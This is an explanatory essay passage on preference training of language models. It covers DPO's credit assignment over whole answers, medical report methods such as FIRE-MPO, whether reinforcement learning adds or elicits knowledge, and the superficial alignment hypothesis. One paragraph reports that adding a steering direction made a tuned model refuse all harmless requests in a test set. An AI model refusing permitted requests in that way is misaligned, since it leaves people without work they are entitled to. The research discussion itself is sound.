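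$$m=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}$$

Here $y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the preferred answer, and $y_{w,<t}$ is everything before it. The loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, depends only on the total $m$, so a gain on "in summary" lowers it as much as an equal gain on "left".

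In an invented example, the preferred X-ray report says "left" and also contains thirty words of polished style, while the rejected report says "right". Training raises the log-probability of each style word by 0.2, making each about 22% more likely, and changes nothing else. The thirty gains add up to 6, which gives a margin of 0.6 when multiplied by a $\beta$ of 0.1, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.437. The probabilities of "left" and "right" have not changed, so the loss has fallen without the model getting any better at reading X-rays.

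Suppose the two reports are identical except for that one word. Everything before it cancels, because both reports have the same tokens in the same context. The words after it may not cancel exactly, since they follow "left" in one report and "right" in the other, but the difference should usually be small. To reach a loss of 0.437, the model now has to change the probabilities it gives to "left" and "right". If each started at 50%, "left" would have to rise to about 99.8%.

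The thirty-word example shows what the loss allows, which isn't necessarily what training does. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), each update makes the whole preferred answer more likely and the whole rejected answer less likely, with a single weight for the pair, so the word "left" gets a push too. But if the preferred answers all share a style, every pair pushes the model towards that style, while one patient's pair may push it towards "left" and the next patient's towards "right". The model can fit both only by connecting the word to the image, which is harder to learn than a style.

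The weight also shrinks as the margin grows. It starts at 0.50, drops to 0.35 once the style words have produced a margin of 0.6, and would be below 0.05 at a margin of 3. A model that learns the style first therefore gets a weaker training signal for stating the correct side of the lung.

If style varies at random between preferred and rejected answers, however, its effects on training should mostly cancel over many pairs, and the facts can have a clearer effect. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward spread over individual tokens. In one example, they took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from "entry level" to management. A model trained with DPO on preferences between whole summaries singled out the changed words and treated the rest much as before.

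That example is encouraging, but it is qualitative. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) cite earlier work in which the same token-level reward gave too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. They suspect that this noise occurs early in training. When they tested their own method, which gives some tokens more credit than others, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

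Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In classic RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt, gives every token in an answer the same coefficient. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues that this suits general text but not medical reports, where some words matter far more to the diagnosis than others. Its method gives extra weight to the tokens that most affect the output of CheXbert, a program that labels the findings in a report. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) instead divides the reward among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. A correctness reward used with GRPO is just as coarse, although irrelevant differences between answers can average out over the model's many new attempts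 at each prompt.

### How much a coarse comparison can still teach

A preferred answer can contain false sentences, and DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, measured how much this hurts accuracy on factual questions. They used an automatic checker to mark each sentence as true or false, and treated the answer with the larger share of true sentences as the preferred one. Ordinary DPO trained on every sentence in both answers, while Mask-DPO skipped false sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected one.

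Llama 3.1 8B started with 49.2% of its sentences correct. Ordinary DPO raised this to 68.4%, and masking raised it to 77.5%. The same checker chose the training pairs and graded the results, which probably inflated the scores for both methods. On FactScore, a separate measure, the model started at 19.4% and reached 23.4% with ordinary DPO and 25.6% with masking. By either measure, ordinary DPO achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that masking did. Comparing whole answers makes the training signal less precise, but it can still improve accuracy substantially when the preferred answer really is more accurate and the same model wrote both.

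How the team produced the preferred answers mattered more than the masking. In one variant, the model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it. Even with masking, the trained model scored 39.4%, nearly 10 points lower than before training.

### Where the reward went in medical models

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues looked for the problem in models that read medical images. They compared their own method, FIRE-MPO, with ordinary DPO and with MMedPO, which gives more weight to clinically important pairs but still compares whole answers.

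All three trained models scored the same chest X-ray reports, some correct and some with medical errors. A tagging program separated medical words, such as findings, locations and measurements, from the rest. For each report, the researchers added up $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the medical words and, separately, over the other words. They then recorded which model gave the highest total on a correct report, or the lowest on an incorrect one. The table shows how often each method won:

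| Words scored | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words, correct reports | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Other words, correct reports | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Medical words, incorrect reports | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Other words, incorrect reports | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

These percentages rank three models against one another, with chance at 33.3%, so DPO's 14.0% does not mean that it put 14% of its reward on medical words. The researchers had a good reason for ranking models, since token-level rewards are comparable for the same word in the same context but not across different positions in an answer. But a method that came a close second on every report would score zero, so the table can't show how large DPO's shortfall is.

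The researchers were also testing their own method, which they had trained to put its reward on medical words. The figures for other words are a useful check because they show that FIRE-MPO didn't win simply by moving further from the reference model everywhere. But the paper goes too far in calling DPO "structurally unable" to represent which tokens matter clinically, given the proof by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. The limitation is that nothing in DPO favours the medical explanation when style explains the same choices.

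### Reference answers as the preferred response

Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers of medical models often use a dataset's reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, whereas the model's tend to be longer and more explanatory. Nearly every pair therefore differs in style, as in the thirty-word example, but here training favours shorter answers rather than the longer ones that clinicians tend to like.

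Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found that a model trained this way copied the length of the reference answers. Its preference accuracy (the share of pairs in which its implied reward ranks the preferred answer higher) rose, but its medical accuracy did not.

Their appendix gives a clearer comparison on two sets of questions about medical images, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The model is HuatuoGPT-Vision, and only the way of building the pairs changes between the trained versions. The first row below is a calculation from its separate scores on closed questions (such as yes or no) and open ones:

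| Preference pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| Reference answer preferred over the model's own | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both answers in the reference style | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Training added about one point when the styles in each pair were mismatched and between one and eight points when they matched, with the same loss over the whole answer in both cases. The choice of style mattered less, though the reference style was slightly better on average. A developer could match the styles without changing the training algorithm.

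The scores in the last row are identical to those for DPO in the paper's main comparison, so the "ordinary" DPO there evidently used well-matched pairs too. Its results were still mixed. HuatuoGPT-Vision's average over the two question sets and a report-writing test rose from 61.21 to 64.46, while the average for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, fell from 63.24 to 62.73. On SLAKE, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 76.6% to 82.4% on closed questions but fell from 56.2% to 50.8% on open ones. FIRE-MPO raised the two models' averages to 69.71 and 67.41.

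### How FIRE-MPO builds and uses its pairs

FIRE-MPO starts with the model's own answer to a question about an image. If the answer says "right lung" and the truth is "left lung", a language model corrects only those words. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. If the answer was already correct, the language model inserts a plausible error, and the original becomes the preferred answer. In reports, the editor may change at most two or three words per sentence. (The same kind of edit can also test a finished model.)

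The ranking loss then counts only the edited words. The thirty style words can't lower it, because they no longer appear in the sum.

Next, one program outlines the part of the image that the question concerns, and another adds noise there. The loss reverses the preference for the damaged image, to discourage correct guesses that don't depend on the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had shown in *mDPO* why this might be necessary. When they removed every image from the preference data, DPO produced a model that scored about the same on a hallucination test as one trained with the images.

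But reversing the preference is an odd way to teach caution. When the left lung is obscured, the sensible answer is that the image doesn't show which side is affected, but the loss favours "right". The step also contributed little, raising HuatuoGPT-Vision's average from 69.34 to 69.72 while its report-writing score fell from 81.79 to 80.70.

The last component of FIRE-MPO is a two-way KL penalty that weights both directions equally. One direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, penalises the model for giving up wording that the reference model would use. The other, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, penalises it for producing wording that the reference model finds unlikely. Without either penalty, the report-writing score dropped from 80.70 to 58.42. The paper's text attributes this drop to removing the first direction, but its table shows that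 the 58.42 comes from removing both. Either direction alone restored most of the average score, which was 68.15 with only the first, 68.99 with only the second and 69.72 with both.

The penalty matters so much partly because the DPO loss can fall even while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this most often when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. When they trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell and that of "Yes" often rose sharply. Minimally edited medical answers are very similar, so a model trained to prefer "left" to "right" could learn to avoid "right" but start writing "both lungs" instead of "left". The penalty limits this by keeping the model close to the reference model.

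D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence outside medicine in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise answers from Llama 3 8B, then compared training on these pairs of original and revised answers with training on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer from scratch. The table gives the change in score at the best of 18 checkpoints, on two versions of a test with known answers. The anchored loss explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

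| Pairs and loss | June version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, DPO | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| Light revisions, DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Light revisions, anchored loss | +7.65 | +5.95 |

Both kinds of pair used the stronger model for the preferred answer, but DPO on the separate answers made Llama worse on both versions. The advantage of the anchored loss is less certain, because most of it disappeared on the August version.

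For FIRE-MPO, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues measured the effects of the preference pairs and the loss separately on SLAKE. DPO on reference-style pairs scored 62.0%. Switching to minimally edited pairs gave 64.3%, switching to the new loss gave 63.8%, and doing both gave 68.1%. The combined gain of 6.1 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 4.1 points.

The comparison with rival methods is weaker evidence than it looks. One rival, Mask-DPO, has the same scores as FIRE-MPO without its KL penalty, and another, RRPO, has the same scores as FIRE-MPO with only the first direction. The same runs seem to appear in the paper both as rivals and as versions of FIRE-MPO. GPT-4o mini both helped to build the question-answering pairs and judged the answers. All the tests were in radiology, on the standard test portions of the datasets used for training.

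### Agreement from a second study of medical reports

*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* identifies much the same problem with a different method. It uses GPT-4o to rewrite the reference report in the wording of the model's draft while keeping the reference's findings. For images, it looks for a real X-ray that matches the draft's mistaken findings and treats the draft as the preferred report for that X-ray. This is more sensible than adding noise to the image, because the draft is correct for the second X-ray.

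The researchers scored the reports by how well their findings matched the reference reports across 14 types of abnormality. The model scored 0.627 before preference training and 0.654 after the full method. When they used the raw reference reports as the preferred answers, the score was 0.638, although the generated reports shared slightly more wording with the references. Training on mismatched pairs therefore improved the clinical score less than half as much as the full method did. The 14 labels don't record which lung is affected, so the score doesn't test the left-or-right case.

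Ordinary DPO also did well with good pairs in this study. On another report-writing model, it raised a similar score from 0.389 to 0.420, while the full method reached 0.437. But when GPT-4o rewrote the reports without a list of the specific findings that were wrong in the draft, training on those bad edits lowered the first model's score to 0.615, below its starting point.

Each of these remedies is a form of preference training, because the model still learns from a preferred answer and a rejected one. The failures therefore come from comparing whole answers and from using pairs that differ in too many ways at once, not from learning from preferences as such. A hospital would get a much better preference pair by matching a model's draft with a radiologist's correction of it than with a report the radiologist dictated from scratch, even if the corrected draft and the dictated report contained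 exactly the same findings.

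## Whether the update adds knowledge or brings out what is already there

Training on even perfect preference pairs may either teach a model a new skill or bring out one it already has. Suppose that training on radiologists' corrections makes a model name the correct lung more often. The model may already have been able to tell the left lung from the right, but unreliably, in which case training brought out an existing skill, which researchers call elicitation. Or it may have lacked the skill until training supplied it, which is acquisition. Accuracy rises in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing the earlier checkpoint repeatedly or examining the model's internals.

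### Why a reward needs something to work on

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has written itself. Take a question with one correct answer, which the model gives with probability $p$, and a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. The average reward is then simply $p$, and training follows its gradient, the change to the parameters that raises it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

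Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer follows $\nabla_\theta \log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. Reinforcement learning's average update points in the same direction but is only $p$ times as large. If the model gives the answer once in a million attempts, the average update is a millionth as large, and in practice there is none until the model happens to produce the answer.

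GRPO rescales rewards so that a rare correct answer counts for more, but this doesn't help when no answer is correct. It takes a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in five is correct, that answer gets +2 and the others get −0.5. If all five are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that methods in this family cannot make progress when the model never produces a correct answer.

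Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can train a model on a fact it would never have written itself, because the developer supplies the text. If a new drug has a maximum dose of 40 mg, the developer can state that in the training data. In RLHF, a verdict of right or wrong on the model's own answer carries at most one bit of information, which is enough to choose between doses the model has proposed but not to supply one it hasn't.

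Preference training methods differ in whether they can add knowledge. Classic RLHF scores the model's own answers, so it is limited to answers the model can already produce. DPO can train on any text, and a preferred report that a radiologist wrote may contain findings the model would never have produced.

It is also hard to show that a model never gives a particular answer. An answer with a 0.5% chance per attempt will be missing from 128 attempts about half the time. And since all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, rewarding one answer changes the probability of others, including answers to questions outside the training data.

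### Recalling facts without reasoning

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewards can improve a model's recall of facts. The models answered short factual questions with a single name or other item, without consulting documents or writing out any reasoning. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so memorising the training answers could not raise the score.

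Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the answer key and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if not. The researchers trained the models on this reward with GRPO, and compared GRPO with three other ways of training on the same questions. SFT trained the models to reproduce the answer key. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on one of the correct ones, for up to 15 rounds. For DPO, the preferred answer came from the answer key, and the rejected answer was the model's most common wrong answer in 16 attempts.

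The first column of scores below is for Llama 3.1 8B. The others are averages over Llama, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, calculated from the paper's results:

| Training | Natural Questions, Llama | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.15% | 24.8% | 55.9% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT | 29.45% | 26.2% | 57.3% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70% | 29.7% | 59.5% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
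| DPO | 30.48% | 25.5% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.39% | 39.1% | 65.2% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, reinforcement learning raised Llama's score by 16 points and DPO raised it by a third of a point. Credit assignment can't explain the weak DPO result, because the answers were only a few words long. Poor labels can't explain it either, because the preferred answers came from the answer key. DPO barely improved accuracy even on the questions it trained on. One possible reason is a problem Razin and colleagues described, in which training lowers the loss without making the preferred answer much more likely. But the researchers used a single DPO recipe with fixed pairs, and refreshing the pairs during training might have worked better.

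The comparison is less fair to SFT because the test did not measure any knowledge SFT had added. SFT quickly taught the model the answers to the training questions, but the test left those facts out. SFT also achieved about four-fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning on PopQA, which covers less well-known subjects. Yang and colleagues describe training on fixed data as insufficient to improve recall, which fits the Natural Questions results much better than the PopQA results.

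The judging model also graded the tests, which probably inflated the gains. People checked 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. The judge had accepted no wrong answers, but it had rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and only 5 of the 64 from after. Correct answers therefore rose by 14 by the judge's count (from 45 to 59) but by only 8 by the human count (from 56 to 64). Some of the measured improvement may have come from answers becoming easier for the judge to recognise as correct, though these samples are too small to show how much.

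### Evidence that the facts were already there

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training and counted the correct ones. They then looked at the questions the model had got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token. Reinforcement learning fixed about 84% of these errors when at least 65 of the 128 samples had been correct, about 52% when 9 to 16 had been, and 6 to 13% when none had been.

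The model can't have learned these facts from the training data, because none of them were in it. It may have guessed a few, but the steep rise suggests that training mostly made correct but unlikely answers more likely. The results for pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, are consistent with this. After training, the model often did as well with one or two attempts as it had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the gap was substantially smaller, because the model could usually find the same answers before training given enough tries.

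The most useful training questions were those with no correct answer in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training questions, and training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on the same number of questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70% of the full gain, and training on the same number with 65 or more produced 31%. Each percentage comes from a separate training run, so they don't add up to 100%.

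The model could learn from questions it had always got wrong because training gave it 40 new attempts at each, five in each of eight passes through the data. An answer with a 0.5% chance per attempt has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 attempts, and once it is rewarded, it becomes more likely in later rounds.

On SimpleQA, however, a set of difficult factual questions, the models started with 4 to 5% of the answers right, and no method improved the average. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of rewards. They saw a similar failure on Natural Questions when they rewarded only answers that exactly matched the answer key, which raised Llama's score by only 2 points. A specialist field has many facts that a general model rarely gets right, so the results of a medical version of this experiment could easily be closer to those on SimpleQA than to those on Natural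 Questions.

The reward that worked in *Beyond Reasoning* was for correct answers, and nobody chose between answers by preference. The paper is therefore not evidence that human preferences bring out knowledge.

The paper labels the starting models "Base", but they had also been through instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show what that earlier post-training taught them. It does show that many correct answers were still unlikely to come up after this post-training, which may even have made some of them less likely. To find out, someone would have to repeat the 128 samples on the pretrained models.

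### Tracing facts inside the model

Another way to look for new knowledge is to compare a model's internal workings before and after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with causal tracing, which finds the places in a model that affect whether it recognises a fact.

A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The experiment runs the model three times:

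1. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers save its activations.
2. The model reads a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. The model reads the false statement again, but the researchers replace the activations at one token in one layer with those saved from the true statement. This is called patching.

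If the patch moves the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the patched location carries information about the fact. Du and colleagues measured the effect as $\log(P(\text{TRUE})/P(\text{FALSE}))$. They repeated this for every token and layer and averaged the results over many pairs of statements to map which locations affected the answer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base model and Meta's instruction-tuned version had correlations between 0.9805 and 0.9978 on seven sets of statements. The results for Mistral 7B were similar. A version of Mistral with only SFT had slightly lower correlations, except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation dropped to −0.08. That model tended to answer "TRUE" to false statements in this set, so patching had little left to change.

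These correlations make the maps look more alike than they are. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Only the subject, the object and the last token had much effect, so most of each map was zero, and two maps that share large areas of zeros will correlate strongly. At single points, the Llama maps still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same few tokens matter before and after post-training, but "nearly identical locations" is a bit strong.

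The researchers also patched activations from one model into the other. Patching from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, while patching in the other direction often failed. The tuned model started as a copy of the base model and can still use its representations, but post-training also created new ones that the base model never learned to use. These could be new ways of representing old facts or of connecting a fact to an answer, and the failed patches don't show which. They do show that post-training changes at least part of how the model represents or uses knowledge.

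Post-training changed refusals more clearly. Du and colleagues found that adding a direction from the instruction-tuned Llama model's activations made that model refuse all the harmless requests in a set. The equivalent direction from the base model caused refusals in only 8% of cases. But a direction that separates true statements from false ones worked about equally well in both models. The instruction-tuned versions had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF or DPO.

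The statements were also very simple. Most were template sentences about where a city is, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger, and the models mostly knew the answers already. Such a test can show that post-training preserved known facts, but it is poor at detecting facts that post-training added.

Clinical reasoning involves combining facts as well as recognising them. Whether a patient should take a certain drug may depend on kidney function on one page of the notes, an allergy on another and a blood test that nobody ordered. Two lawyers may know the same statute and disagree about whether it covers the case. The update could leave every relevant fact stored where it was and still make the model much better, or worse, at combining them.

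### The same argument about reasoning

The debate over whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones has been fiercest in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with correctness rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after.

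An update can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, as an invented example with two problems shows. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@$k$ on that problem, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose that before the update, the model solves each problem 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. The update then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Averaged over both problems, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

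Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained the reasoning and that reinforcement learning only made it easier to sample. They also found that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write, though they checked this on just two competition problems. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one raised the small model's score at every number of attempts, as one would expect if supplied text can add something that rewarding a model's own answers can't.

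One objection is that a model given 256 attempts may reason badly and still reach the right number by luck, especially when the answer is a small integer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied persuasion) therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. On Minerva there was no improvement, and on two easier sets the difference was small.

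Wen, Liu and colleagues also prove why rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning, then on average GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive weight and unsound reasoning a negative one. The proof depends on this condition. They acknowledge that a bias from pretraining can lead a model to the right answer for the wrong reason, and the model that always writes "left" is an example.

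The weak point of their experiment is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked reasoning on competition problems. The team ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and for five of six very hard AIME problems they found at least one sound solution from the untrained model, so luck doesn't explain everything the untrained models solved. Yue and colleagues' sample was tiny and the two teams used different models, so both results can be true.

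Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) may offer the best reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that falling pass@256 scores hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But that training can narrow the range of solutions the model tries on other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 on two sets of problems from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number that it had previously solved now defeated all 256 attempts.

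When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its starting level on the harder sets. This version of training could work without a success because it gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of comparing it with the group average, so it could make those answers less likely and others more likely. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three of the competition's 30 problems. On the other three sets, pass@256 rose by less than half a point or not at all.

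Chen and colleagues also note that standard answer checkers in mathematics expect the final answer in a box, and sometimes mark a model wrong when it solved the problem but presented the answer badly. They therefore interpret part of the early gain, even from correctness rewards, as better instruction-following.

### Experiments where the researchers know what the model has seen

Much of this disagreement comes from not knowing what was in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations during pretraining, and reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to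 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20. Training on problems that were much too hard did not have this effect.

The researchers also varied how often the pretraining data included problems set in a particular context, such as a school instead of a zoo. With none or 0.1% of such problems, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that context. With 1%, it did, even for problems ten times as long as the examples the model had seen in that context.

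In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to control which methods a model knew for solving arithmetic puzzles. One version learned to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third learned from a random mixture of the two. All three started with about 80% accuracy on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forwards-only model levelled off at around 60% and the backwards-only model at around 50%. The model that knew both methods learned which to use for each puzzle and scored at least 95%. The researchers did not see reinforcement learning produce a new method in any version.

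Combining known skills can still produce something that looks new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this through the length of a chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. Although it can usually do each step, it solves the whole problem only about once in 800 attempts, and even 256 attempts would probably all fail. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it solves the whole problem 55% of the time.

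Such combinations have limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained to write programs that simulate moving objects solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined familiar features in unfamiliar ways, but almost none that involved a new kind of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a gain of nearly 70 points on one isolated mathematical skill but much weaker results on problems that required combining two skills. Results also depend on how the model is prepared. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model scored 10.5% on unfamiliar combinations of skills after SFT directly on combined problems, and 36.9% after SFT on the separate skills followed by reinforcement learning on the combinations.

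By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a consensus that the outcome depends on how close a task is to what the model can already do. Reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its current ability. Research is increasingly about how to avoid losing existing abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that these losses occur mostly on problems the model rarely solved before reinforcement learning, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model finds a correct one.

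Pass@k doesn't always fall, either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of training on school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, though the latter is a difference of only three problems out of 128. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted arithmetic errors from the model's activations, and these worked about equally well at every checkpoint. The model's representation of errors seems not to have changed, but little change would be expected when accuracy rose by only 3 points.

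Almost all of these experiments used short training runs and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what the largest models can learn this way. They also used correctness rewards, which are more favourable to learning than human ratings. With such a reward, a model that has read about a rare disease and occasionally diagnoses it could learn to diagnose it reliably. With RLHF, the model would also need a rater who recognised the correct diagnosis. If the disease was missing from the model's training text, even a good rater would have no correct diagnosis to choose.

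## How much of post-training is a change of style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of the view that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, they argued, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

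### A thousand examples, or three

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the team wrote most of the rest in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

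The result may reflect pretraining as much as any weakness in RLHF, because OpenAI had built DaVinci003 on a different base model. The prompts were also mostly open-ended, and the main test was which answer people preferred. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, objects that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark tests. It also concedes that they never defined how well a model must perform to count as sufficiently tuned, which makes their prediction hard to refute.

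Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a prompt called URIAL instead of training. It is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions and three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models graded each model's answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL. The chat version, which had been through SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.67. At 7 billion parameters, the chat version scored slightly higher than the base version with URIAL, 4.47 to 4.33.

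Lin and colleagues also took answers written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The rankings differed most for words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The base model mostly ranked factual words first too, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs.

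These percentages may understate the effect of post-training. The base model is given everything the chat model has already written, so a good opening helps it predict the same next tokens. The count also gives every token equal weight. In an X-ray report of 100 tokens, the remaining 7.8% would be about eight tokens, and changing just one could make the report name the wrong lung.

Llama 2's chat models had been through both SFT and RLHF, so none of this isolates preference training. *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert's appendix to the RLHF Book, does isolate it by comparing two explanations of RLHF from the same Tülu 3 model, one from before DPO and one from after. Lambert describes the information as similar, and the second answer as longer, with more structure and formatting. But the second answer also explains that a system can infer a reward from people's comparisons, which is the central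 idea of RLHF. The first only mentions "preferences between actions" in a list. The earlier checkpoint may well have encoded this idea too, but a reader would have learned more from the second answer.

Training that improves style can also reduce measured ability. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

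### Tests with right answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced the question of which answer people liked with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and questions that take several steps. The scores followed a power law:

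$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

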